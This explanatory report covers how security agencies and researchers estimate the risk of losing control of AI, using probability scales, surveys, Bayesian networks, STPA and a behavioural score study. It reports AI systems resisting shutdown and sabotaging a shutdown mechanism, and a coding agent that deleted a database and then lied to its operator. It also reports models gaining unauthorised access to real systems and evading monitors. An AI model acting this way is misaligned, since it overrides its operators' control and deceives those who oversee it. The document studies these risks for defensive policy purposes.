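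Engineers in the Navy and the Army have begun to adapt the method. Green summarises 14 tasks that Bruce Nagy, of the Navy's weapons centre at China Lake, wrote for checking AI functions. The tasks cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing, and how many a programme must carry out depends on how much confidence it needs. Each task includes questions for developers about the function's safety and reliability. Nagy's worked example involves two delivery robots and their route planners rather than a weapon in combat.

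This keeps the logic of the criticality index but widens what engineers examine. Green's list of possible causes of accidents includes mislabelled training data and data that lacks rare situations. In the case of the gun, a shortage of helicopter pictures could therefore count as the cause of a hazard even if all the code was correct. Green also notes that safety staff often do not understand machine learning, so some may be unable to judge the answers to Nagy's questions.

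The Army's work comes from the safety office of its Aviation and Missile Command, which certifies equipment before soldiers receive it. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel (2024) expects the office to receive requests to certify AI systems with levels of autonomy up to the point where a person can still override their decisions, but not yet beyond it. Mutuel wants safety engineers involved from the preparation of the training data to the monitoring of the system in service. The office also supplements the older analyses with system-theoretic analysis, which looks for both broken parts and unsafe interactions between people, software and equipment. Mutuel considers this promising but "not a complete solution".

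The Pentagon wants contractors to deliver new software continuously, but a retrained model may make different mistakes from the one it replaces. Because an official accepts the risk of one configuration, a strict reading of the rules would require a new acceptance after every retraining. Mutuel's office has started to revise its software safety regulation for AI, and it will need a rule for how large a change requires a new acceptance.

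## How do security agencies estimate risks that have no track record?

Intelligence analysts often have nothing to test when they judge whether a foreign army will invade or a new technology will escape control. An engineer who rates a weapon's hazard as "Remote" or "Improbable" can at least test the hardware. An official reading an analyst's written judgement needs to know how likely the analyst thinks the event is and how good the evidence is.

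### What "probable" means

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a historian at the CIA who had worked on the estimate, what the phrase meant. Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

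Kent told this story in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, and proposed fixing the meaning of each term. "Probable", for instance, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. Many analysts objected that numbers would imply more precision than the evidence allowed. The US agencies eventually got a common scale in the 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their standards for analysis. British agencies use a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick.

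| US term | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
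| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

The British scale leaves gaps between its bands, so analysts don't have to argue over whether a chance is 19% or 21%. The two countries also use different words for some probabilities, such as a 40% chance, which is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one.

A printed scale only partly solves Kent's problem. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how people read the similar scale in UN climate reports. Even when readers could consult the scale, they took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than it specified. Their interpretations matched the scale better when the text gave the numbers next to the words.

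Neither scale suits very rare events. The lowest US band goes no lower than 1%, and the lowest British band covers everything from one in 20 down to one in a billion. On the British scale, a warhead that meets the one-in-a-million limit and a warhead with a one-in-30 chance of exploding in a crash would both count as "remote". Neither scale sets a time period, so the analyst has to state one, because an event that is a remote chance this year may be likely over a century.

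### Why analysts state confidence separately

Directive 203 distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement. Confidence may be high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of the sources and the reasoning. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. In January 2025, the CIA judged with low confidence that the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely to have originated in research than in nature. Low confidence meant that the evidence was thin enough for a new report to easily reverse the judgement, not that the CIA doubted the research explanation.

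Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives this distinction a mathematical form. For example, someone might have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so the evidence for a star has a strength of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, because only two are known to be blank, and Lohn calls this 4/6 Plausibility. If they had to give a single probability, they might reasonably say 1/3, since one of the three sides they have seen has a star. But a single probability doesn't show the gap between 1/6 and 4/6, which comes from not knowing the other three sides.

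For AI, Lohn suggests that experts give three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. In one study, a group of people concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%, which is 250 times lower. Lohn shows that the 25% could stand for very different views:

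- (0.25, 0.75, 0): the expert claims to know the odds and thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely
- (0.001, 0.003, 0.996): the expert has almost no evidence either way

In both cases, a quarter of the expert's evidence points to catastrophe. An official should respond to the two cases differently, because research could greatly change the second estimate but would hardly affect the first.

The three numbers are still subjective, and experts may be no better at judging their own ignorance than at judging the risk. Officials also face a hard choice when Belief is near zero and Plausibility is near one. Lohn's practical advice is easier to follow. Officials who are given a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

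### Scoring a scenario

A national risk assessment has to compare floods, terrorist attacks and power cuts on one chart. The British government keeps its assessment secret but publishes a summary, the National Risk Register. For each risk, officials first write a "reasonable worst case", the worst version of the event that is still plausible. They then estimate how likely this scenario is and how much harm it would do.

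The 2023 register has five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. For most accidents and natural hazards, these give the chance of the event happening within five years. The five impact levels cover deaths, economic cost, damage to essential services and other harms. The top level, "catastrophic", starts at just over 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit, the same flaw as in the Pentagon's severity table. The government treated AI mainly as a long-term, "chronic" risk and left it off the chart.

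For attacks, officials cannot count past cases as they can for floods, so they look at what an attacker wants and is able to do, and at how exposed the target is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sets out the American equivalent:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Multiplying separate estimates of threat and vulnerability works tolerably for a terrorist attack on a port. The method is harder to apply to losing control of AI, because weak oversight is normally a vulnerability but could also turn the AI system itself into a threat. Threat and vulnerability would then rise together, and multiplying separate estimates of them would understate the risk, just as multiplying the failure probabilities of two safeguards does when one fault can defeat both.

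The COVID-19 pandemic showed how much a risk estimate depends on the choice of scenario. The 2017 register estimated between 20,000 and 750,000 deaths for pandemic flu, but only up to about 100 for a new infectious disease other than flu. COVID-19 was in the second category, yet it killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, which was within the range for flu. In 2024 the public inquiry into the pandemic criticised the government for relying on a single scenario for each risk.

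*Dark Speculation* (2025) applies a more basic form of this worry to frontier AI, arguing that a probability means little if nobody can list the possible outcomes. It proposes that people imagine many different catastrophes in a structured way, and that analysts then estimate the probability and losses of each. A wider range of scenarios might well have included a deadly coronavirus. But there is no natural point at which to stop inventing scenarios, and the estimated total risk will tend to grow as people add more.

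### The British method applied to AI

In 2025 an Australian team applied the British method to AI. According to Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law assessed five threats. They first judged how likely each was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, which meant about nine deaths or A$20 million of economic cost. They then judged how severe the harm would be if it happened. The percentages below are shares of experts:

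| Threat | At least 55% likely | "Significant" harm or worse | Government measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents that do their task badly | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| AI agents that exceed their authority | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Misuse of models that anyone can download | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities, such as weapons knowledge | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| Loss of control by an AI laboratory | 18% | 74% | 93% |

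Loss of control was the threat that the fewest experts thought likely, but 54% expected it to be "catastrophic" if it happened, which meant more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion of damage. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist by members of the team, put its likelihood at 10–20% within five years and called this "far from a remote chance". On the British scale, 10–20% is above a remote chance, which is at most 5%, but is still "highly unlikely".

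The team also likened losing control of AI to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence. The British register gives a catastrophic pandemic a 5–25% chance over five years, and the Australian estimate of 10–20% for losing control falls within that band. But the British figure is the chance of the worst case, while the Australian one is the chance of any harm above the "moderate" threshold. If half of such losses of control were catastrophic, the comparable figure would be 5–10%, and the claim would stand. If only a tenth were, it would be 1–2%, one band lower. The experts' views on severity don't settle that fraction, because 54% is the share of experts who expected a catastrophe, not the probability of one.

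Good Ancestors, a charity that campaigns for an Australian AI law and a national AI safety institute, cited the results in support of both. That is no reason to dismiss the study. Its team published the method so that agencies could repeat it, and a government should do so with experts it has chosen itself.

The US government commissioned a broader study after Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risks in 2022. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examined six hazards for the Department of Homeland Security: AI, asteroids and comets, abrupt climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. According to RAND, the research organisation that did the study, the main finding was that overall risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade.

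Some of the hazards are easier to quantify than others. Scientists can estimate the rates of asteroid strikes and huge eruptions from craters, telescope surveys and old ash layers, but AI has left no such record. Willis and colleagues instead described several ways it could contribute to a catastrophe, including by making nuclear war or a pandemic more likely, disrupting governments and infrastructure, and leaving humanity without control over its future. They could discuss how these dangers might change over ten years, but they had no rate that an official could compare with the asteroid figure when deciding how to divide a budget.

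### Asking the officials themselves

For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked American national security practitioners for numerical estimates. Two of the four researchers work for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and the other two for the Forecasting Research Institute, which also advised on the questions. The team sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had served in the US government, typically for about ten years.

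The team used a convenience sample, inviting people it could reach through professional networks and participants' suggestions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who already see AI as an important issue. The Future of Life Institute funded the work. It has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

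The low response rate adds uncertainty too. Of the 350 people invited, 111 responded, and about 56 of them gave an answer at or above the median to any given question. The share of all invitees who would have done so could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the 239 nonrespondents would have, to 84%, if all of them would have. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but the survey does not show where it lies.

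Respondents gave a median probability of 33% that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, with clusters towards both ends. Most respondents (87%) put the probability at 10% or higher.

Some of this disagreement may come from the wording. "AI operates outside human control" could describe one agent that ignores its operator for an afternoon or a permanent loss of control over the most powerful systems. The phrase doesn't specify how many systems are involved, how long the episode lasts, whether people can recover or whether anyone is harmed. Within weeks of the survey's closing, companies disclosed events that fit the loose reading, in which frontier models had broken out of their test environments and acted against real computer systems. Someone who read the question that way should have answered close to 100%, while someone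 who took it to mean a permanent loss of control could reasonably have said 5%. These two readings would produce clusters at both ends even if everybody agreed about the technology.

The median probability for the scenario was 33%, but the Institute for Security and Technology's web page on the survey mistakenly reports that 33% of respondents expected it. The page also describes the scenario as AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", which is much stricter than the wording that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use.

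Answers to another question suggest that many respondents had something milder in mind than a permanent AI takeover. Asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, 60% put the chance below 5%. If the typical respondent gives loss of control a 33% chance within ten years, and such a catastrophe less than 5% over a longer period, then a loss of control has less than a one-in-six chance of leading to a catastrophe on that scale. The comparison is rough because the medians come from different questions, but the answers are hard to reconcile with a typical respondent who expects a permanent takeover.

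The 33% seems at first to agree with the Australian result. If the chance is the same every year, 33% over ten years is equivalent to

1 − √(1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.18

or 18% over five years, inside the Australian range of 10–20%. But the Australian experts were judging the chance of serious harm in one country, and the Americans were given no threshold of harm at all. Similar answers to such different questions do not confirm each other.

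The survey's most quoted finding is about the highest chance of catastrophe that society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% chose a limit below 1%, 12% chose 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to give one. The institute named the project partly after Arthur Compton, who had likewise given a limit for the risk he would accept, three in a million.

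Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave usable answers to both questions. Of these, 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above their own limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sometimes shorten this to "above", but only 45% chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit. The other 16% chose the same range for both, so their estimate could be slightly above or below their limit. This means about 25 of the 111 respondents clearly thought the risk was higher than society should accept. That is still striking among people who have worked in government, but it is far from showing that the profession as a whole agrees.

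A more structured method is the Delphi study, a form of expert elicitation in which specialists answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes one with 272 experts. They judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes, according to the study's paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

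Such figures are hard to combine. If no two of the 24 catastrophes could happen together, the chance of at least one would be the sum of their chances, which is impossible because that sum is more than 120%. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be at least 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. If they were all descriptions of one disaster, it might be little more than 5%. People asked about dangers one at a time also tend to give estimates that add up to too much, as psychologists have found in many other fields. Revising answers in a group can remove misunderstandings and careless errors, but it cannot add evidence that nobody in the group has.

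### How good are trained forecasters?

Some people do predict political events well. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast events such as elections, wars and treaties. The winning team, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, found that about an hour of training made forecasts more accurate, as did working in groups. The top 2%, whom they called superforecasters, stayed ahead from year to year, which luck would not explain.

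Professional analysts can forecast well too. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked more than 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them well calibrated, meaning that events the analysts called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. When the forecasts were off, they were mostly too cautious. Jeffrey Friedman led another study of the IARPA tournament, which found that rounding forecasts to the bands of a scale like Directive 203's made them less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. So Kent's opponents were wrong to think that numbers would add only false precision.

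But most of the tournament's questions had answers within a year, and many concerned things that happen fairly often. Tetlock had earlier found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away. A superforecaster asked about AI in 2050 has had no feedback on such questions.

Very small probabilities are also nearly impossible to check. Tournaments usually score a forecast by the square of its error, so lower is better. According to Lohn, the median superforecaster in one study put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Compare that with a forecaster who says 3%. If the event does not happen, their scores are

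0.0038² ≈ 0.00001 and 0.03² = 0.0009

The difference between the two forecasters' scores is tiny compared with the errors on ordinary questions, even though one forecaster thinks the danger is eight times greater than the other does. Finding out which forecaster is more accurate would take a hundred or more similar risks with known outcomes. If the event is human extinction, nobody will be alive to score the forecasts after it happens.

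Forecasters' answers to shorter-term questions provide some indirect evidence of how reliable their long-term risk estimates are. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists about the risks of extinction and about nearer events. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it about 9%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One surprise does not discredit a group of forecasters, but underestimating the pace of AI progress would also affect their estimates of AI risk.

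*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that governments should not use such figures at all, because no past events are suitable for comparison and there is no theory from which to calculate the odds. Both points are correct about extinction but weaker for milder losses of control, because incidents involving AI agents are now frequent enough to count. A forecaster could reasonably estimate how many serious incidents companies will disclose next year, then check the estimate against the actual number.

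### Watching for warning signs

During the Cold War, Western intelligence agencies could not reliably calculate the chance of a Soviet attack in a given year. Instead, they listed the preparations an attack would require, such as moving troops and stockpiling equipment, and watched for signs that these had begun. This method is called indications and warning.

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology proposed using it for AI. An indicator is a behaviour that would suggest a loss of control is developing, and an indication is evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Resisting shutdown, for example, is an indicator. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported an indication of it in 2025, when it found that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. The other indicators include deceiving operators, manipulating vulnerable users, acquiring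 resources without permission, hiding misaligned goals, competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new setting, and behaving gradually worse in use.

The institute's scale of warning levels starts at 0, normal operation. The criteria for the higher levels are roughly these:

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
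| 3 | Similar incidents across different uses, or two indicators together in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrective measures don't work, and harm is occurring at scale |

The institute took no position on the current level, and one of its own examples shows why choosing one would be hard. In 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's database, then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its operator that the data could not be restored. As an isolated incident, this is level 2. But the institute sees both deception and a rudimentary form of self-preservation in it, and two indicators in one system make level 3. The agent also concealed what it had done and caused measurable harm, which are criteria for level 4. Two agencies could study the same evidence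 and report different levels, much as Kent's colleagues read different odds into the same phrase.

A sign is only useful as a warning if it appears more often before the event than it does otherwise. Suppose an official starts with a 10% chance of a serious loss of control, and suppose a certain sign would appear in 90% of the cases that lead to one (these figures are invented). If it also appeared in 60% of the cases that end safely, seeing it would raise the chance to

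(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

or only 14%. If it appeared in just 5% of the safe cases, the same calculation gives 67%. The institute reports that people have already observed all seven of its indicators, in experiments and in real use. That makes the problem less speculative, but nobody knows how often such behaviour ends harmlessly, so nobody can say how much it should raise the estimate.

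The method has a mixed record even for predicting attacks by armies. In 1973 Israeli intelligence saw Egyptian and Syrian forces massing but still judged war unlikely, because it was convinced that Egypt would not attack without better aircraft. In the winter of 2021–22, US intelligence watched Russian forces gather around Ukraine and correctly warned of an invasion. In both cases analysts could see the signs because an army cannot easily hide its tanks. But several of the AI indicators are forms of concealment, so a model may be scheming even if testers find no sign of it.

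Security practitioners disagree about whether reliable signs would precede an "AGI-like" system, meaning one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed them, 39% were confident that there would be such signs and 39% were sceptical. Only 5% were very confident. In the foreword to the survey, two senior figures treat this as disagreement about whether a loss of control would be visible in time, but the question was about the arrival of a human-level system. A laboratory could announce such a system months in advance and still lose control of it without warning. It could also lose control of a less capable system.

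Suppose, for illustration, that a serious loss of control would give reliable warning half the time, and that there are never false alarms. An official who starts with a 10% chance and sees no sign should then lower it to

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.053

or about 5%. Even under these generous assumptions, the absence of any warning removes only half the risk. A government that waits for a sign before preparing would be caught unprepared in half of the cases that matter.

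A sign may also come too late. The institute warns that systems may already be in wide use by level 4, and that AI can act faster than people can respond. The Federation of American Scientists advises officials to ask whether the evidence that would change their minds about any AI policy is likely to arrive in time. Cold War planners prepared their responses to a Soviet mobilisation in advance, but governments have no agreed procedure for acting on a warning about AI.

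## Can the risk of losing control of advanced AI be modelled?

A single estimate of the chance of losing control of AI, such as 33%, combines several questions that a risk model splits up: whether a system could do serious damage, whether it would try, whether the safeguards would fail, and whether people would then be unable to recover. Specialists can debate each question separately, and tests can narrow down some of the answers.

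The methods are far from settled. The EU's Code of Practice calls on the companies with the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code doesn't define this term and that experts don't agree on what it means. They held a workshop with 22 specialists, which mainly produced a list of open questions.

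### From a scenario to a number

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as both building scenarios and estimating risk. Building scenarios means mapping the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and estimating risk means judging how likely those steps are and how bad the harm would be. Most published work on AI does only one of these. Companies mainly measure what their models can do, but a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its result. If a model solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises, that figure is not the probability of any event outside the exercises.

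A defence agency that uses an AI agent to maintain its supply software might model the probability that, within a year, the agent shuts down the supply system without authorisation and staff need more than a day to regain control. All the figures are illustrative.

| Step | Question | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Could the agent shut the system down with the access it has? | 10% | 30% | 90% |
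| Tendency | If it could, would it do so without authorisation at some point in the year? | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Safeguards | If it tried, would monitoring and access limits fail to stop it? | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Recovery | If they failed, would staff need more than a day to regain control? | 2% | 10% | 50% |

The agency could estimate capability by testing the agent on a copy of the network, and the last two steps by running drills. Experts would have to supply most of the range for tendency. The probabilities are conditional, meaning that each assumes the earlier steps have already happened, so the modeller can multiply them. The middle values give

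0.3 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00003

or one in 33,000 per year.

That figure does not show how little the experts know. Multiplying the four low values gives one in 25 million, and multiplying the four high values gives one in 44. Modellers usually estimate the results between these extremes with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value at random from each range, multiplies the four, and repeats this many thousands of times. The modeller has to decide how likely each value is to be drawn. One option is to make the tendency as likely to fall between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, and to treat the other ranges in the same proportional way. Nine-tenths of the results then lie between about one in 900,000 and one in 1,300. Their average is one in 5,700, which is six times higher than the answer from the middle values, because a few high results raise the average more than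 the many low ones reduce it.

This simulation assumes that the experts' errors are unrelated, but an agency that has underestimated its agent's skill has probably also overestimated its safeguards and drills. If all four values rise and fall together, the average becomes one in 590.

The steps may also depend on a common cause that the experts have missed, as in warhead safety. Here that cause would be the agent's skill. The 10% for safeguards might come from drills in which the agent made clumsy mistakes. An agent skilled enough to shut down the whole system might defeat the safeguards 60% of the time and the recovery plan 50% of the time. The result would then be 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.0009, or about one in 1,100.

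| Calculation | Chance per year | Range of nine-tenths of results | Below a limit of 1 in 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle values | 1 in 33,000 | – | Yes |
| Simulation with unrelated errors | 1 in 5,700 on average | 1 in 900,000 to 1 in 1,300 | Yes |
| Simulation with errors that move together | 1 in 590 on average | 1 in 13 million to 1 in 86 | No |
| Middle values, corrected for a skilled agent | 1 in 1,100 | – | Barely |

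Both simulations use the same expert ranges. Their results fall on different sides of the limit only because they make different assumptions about how the errors are related. An official who sees just the final figure would not notice this difference. Touzet and colleagues found that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependence. They review several remedies, including copulas, mathematical functions that specify how strongly several uncertain quantities move together. But somebody still has to choose that strength, and there is little data on AI agents to base the choice on.

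### Working back from a tolerable harm

Jackson and colleagues compare scenario-based estimation with a proposal to use Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and arrows run from causes to effects. A table for each node gives its probability for every combination of its causes.

The supply agent's skill could be one such cause. Say there is a 10% chance that the agent is "evasive", meaning much harder to control than its tests suggested. If it is, the safeguards and the recovery plan each fail 55% of the time, and otherwise each fails 5% of the time. On average each still fails 10% of the time, as in the first table. But the chance that both fail is

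(0.1 × 0.55²) + (0.9 × 0.05²) = 0.0325

which is more than three times the 0.01 that comes from multiplying the averages.

The agency can also use the network to update its estimates after an incident. If the safeguards fail once, the chance that the agent is evasive rises from 10% to 55%, and the chance that the recovery plan would fail rises from 10% to about 33%. So the agency has reason to strengthen its recovery plan after a monitoring failure, even if the failure did no harm.

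A regulator can also run the calculation backwards. It might start by deciding that one such shutdown in 100,000 years is tolerable. With a 1% tendency and a 3.25% chance that both protections fail, the chance that the agent has the necessary capability must be no more than

0.00001 ÷ (0.01 × 0.0325) ≈ 0.03

or 3%. A regulator who overlooked the shared cause would have allowed 10%. Developers could then design tests to show whether a new agent is under the limit, and they would know the limit before they had built the agent.

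Scenario-based estimation suits an agency that already has a particular system and wants to find its weakest point, but it doesn't establish whether the resulting risk is acceptable. Working back from a tolerable harm settles that question first, but requires a government to state what harm it will tolerate. A limit calculated for one route to disaster also doesn't protect against the others. Large networks are hard to fill in. A node with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues warn that experts find it hard to give well-calibrated values for these probabilities. An agency can combine the approaches by using a network to do the calculations for its scenarios.

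Neither approach solves the problem of failures nobody has listed. Engineers who analyse a reactor can identify most of the ways it might fail, because they know its parts and the conditions it runs in. Jackson and colleagues consider this kind of analysis a poor fit for language models, which work in open-ended settings, make decisions in ways that are hard to inspect and can fail in ways that hide the error. They describe an adaptation by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, in which assessors systematically examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge, the resources it can reach and the areas of life it could affect. The assessors report broad bands of risk instead of exact probabilities and write down their assumptions.

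Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the accident. For the supply agent, such a requirement might be that the backups sit on a separate system that the agent cannot reach. Engineers can verify this without knowing anything about the agent's tendencies. They have no comparable way to guarantee how the model inside the agent will behave, so Touzet and colleagues want more research into AI systems that people can prove are safe.

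### Looking for unsafe commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) doesn't need probabilities. Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety engineer, developed it from the idea that accidents happen when a system's controls fail to keep it within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply it to AI. The analysis has four steps:

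1. List the losses to prevent, and the hazardous states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands to each part and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, work out how it could be unsafe.
4. Look for the reasons why that might happen.

In the third step, analysts consider four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the supply agent, one important command is to cut off its access:

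| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The operator sees a reassuring status report, which the agent wrote |
| Somebody gives it when it is not needed | Staff cut the agent off halfway through an update, and the supply system stops working |
| It comes at the wrong time | Approval takes an hour, and the agent needs a minute to do the damage |
| It lasts for the wrong time | Staff restore access before they have found the cause |

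Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to be especially difficult with AI, because people and AI systems can work at very different speeds. The method adds the ability to identify accidents like the misleading status report, which a fault tree made up of component failures could easily leave out because the screen works and the operator follows the procedure. The remedy is also clear without estimating a probability, since the operator needs feedback from a source that the agent doesn't write.

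The Pentagon has used STPA for about two decades. In the mid-2000s, the Missile Defense Agency applied it to the US ballistic missile defence system shortly before deployment. According to Leveson, the analysts found so many ways for the system to launch an interceptor by mistake that the agency delayed deployment and testing for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component was working as intended. The Army safety office that certifies AI software has also begun to use this kind of analysis.

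Barrett and colleagues made a table of prompts to help analysts find causes specific to AI. One prompt covers a system whose goals differ from those its designers intended, and which obeys a command to stop only when stopping doesn't interfere with its own goals. Another covers regulators who fall behind the technology, so that a system's operators never receive adequate safety limits. They show how to use the table with the example of an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

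There is a good argument for extending STPA to AI, because it already covers organisations, where people may deceive their managers and nobody can inspect their reasoning. Barrett and colleagues make this comparison but caution that AI could differ in the speed and scale of its deception. They analysed only people supervising an AI system in operation, leaving out interacting groups of agents, systems that change their own training, and control shared between people and AI. Agencies may want to use at least groups of agents and shared control. Barrett and colleagues also acknowledge that no method of hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every danger.

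Officials can't use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to determine whether the remaining risk is one in a thousand or one in a million. It is most useful before anyone estimates probabilities, because it can identify steps missing from a scenario, and modellers can't assign a probability to a step they have left out.

### Checking a score against behaviour

Most AI risk models have never been tested on whether their outputs predict anything. In November 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues, a team based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published an attempt at such a test, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They gave each of 13 AI models a loss-of-control score and compared the scores with how the models behaved in contained simulations.

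The score comes from three factors, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = motive × capability × evasion

Motive covers five tendencies, including self-preservation, power-seeking and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Capability covers autonomy, hacking skills and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Evasion covers five aspects, including awareness of monitoring, deception and sabotage. Huang and colleagues measured these 13 aspects with 29 sets of tests and averaged the results within each factor. They then multiplied the three averages because they think loss of control requires all three factors at once. A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.5 for evasion would score 0.12, and a model with zero for evasion would score zero overall.

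They then wrote 20 scenarios in which an agent could pursue a harmful aim, with 20 variants of each, making 400 cases. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, acted as the monitor, reviewing each run after it ended. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful aim and the monitor did not catch it.

Models with higher scores failed more often. The correlation between a model's overall score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. When Huang and colleagues compared scores and failures for each model in each scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57. Squaring these correlations shows that the score accounts for about 70% of the variation between models, but only a third of the variation between model-scenario pairs. The score was therefore much better at predicting which models would fail more often than at predicting in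 which scenarios a given model would fail.

Even the 0.84 correlation is uncertain, because it is based on 13 models. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.95, but it assumes the models are independent, and five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

The factors helped explain why models failed. GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro despite having similar capabilities, and Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to evasion. They also trained Qwen3.5-27B to correct the motives on which it had scored worst, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25% with little loss of general ability. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect from this model lowered the rate to 22%.

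The score ranks models, but it is not a probability. No model scored above 0.17, yet Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of cases before the extra training. It isn't possible to tell from a ranking whether any of the models is safe enough to use.

The correlation may also make the score look more predictive than it is. Some of the evasion tests require a model to complete a risky task without the monitor noticing, which is close to the definition of failure in the simulations, so the two results would tend to agree. In some of the published examples, the agent's instructions encourage or order the harmful act, so a failure partly measures obedience to bad instructions. A ministry's agent, by contrast, would normally start with a legitimate task. A model that deliberately underperformed on the capability tests could also lower its own score. Huang and colleagues found little such behaviour in the 13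 models studied, but all were already behind the frontier when the study appeared.

Huang and colleagues accept that contained simulations are not real losses of control, and that more realistic ones are needed. But the same behaviour that looks harmless in a simulation can do real harm if the containment fails. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without access to the internet, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. The incidents don't show how often a model would act this way if it knew that its targets were real.

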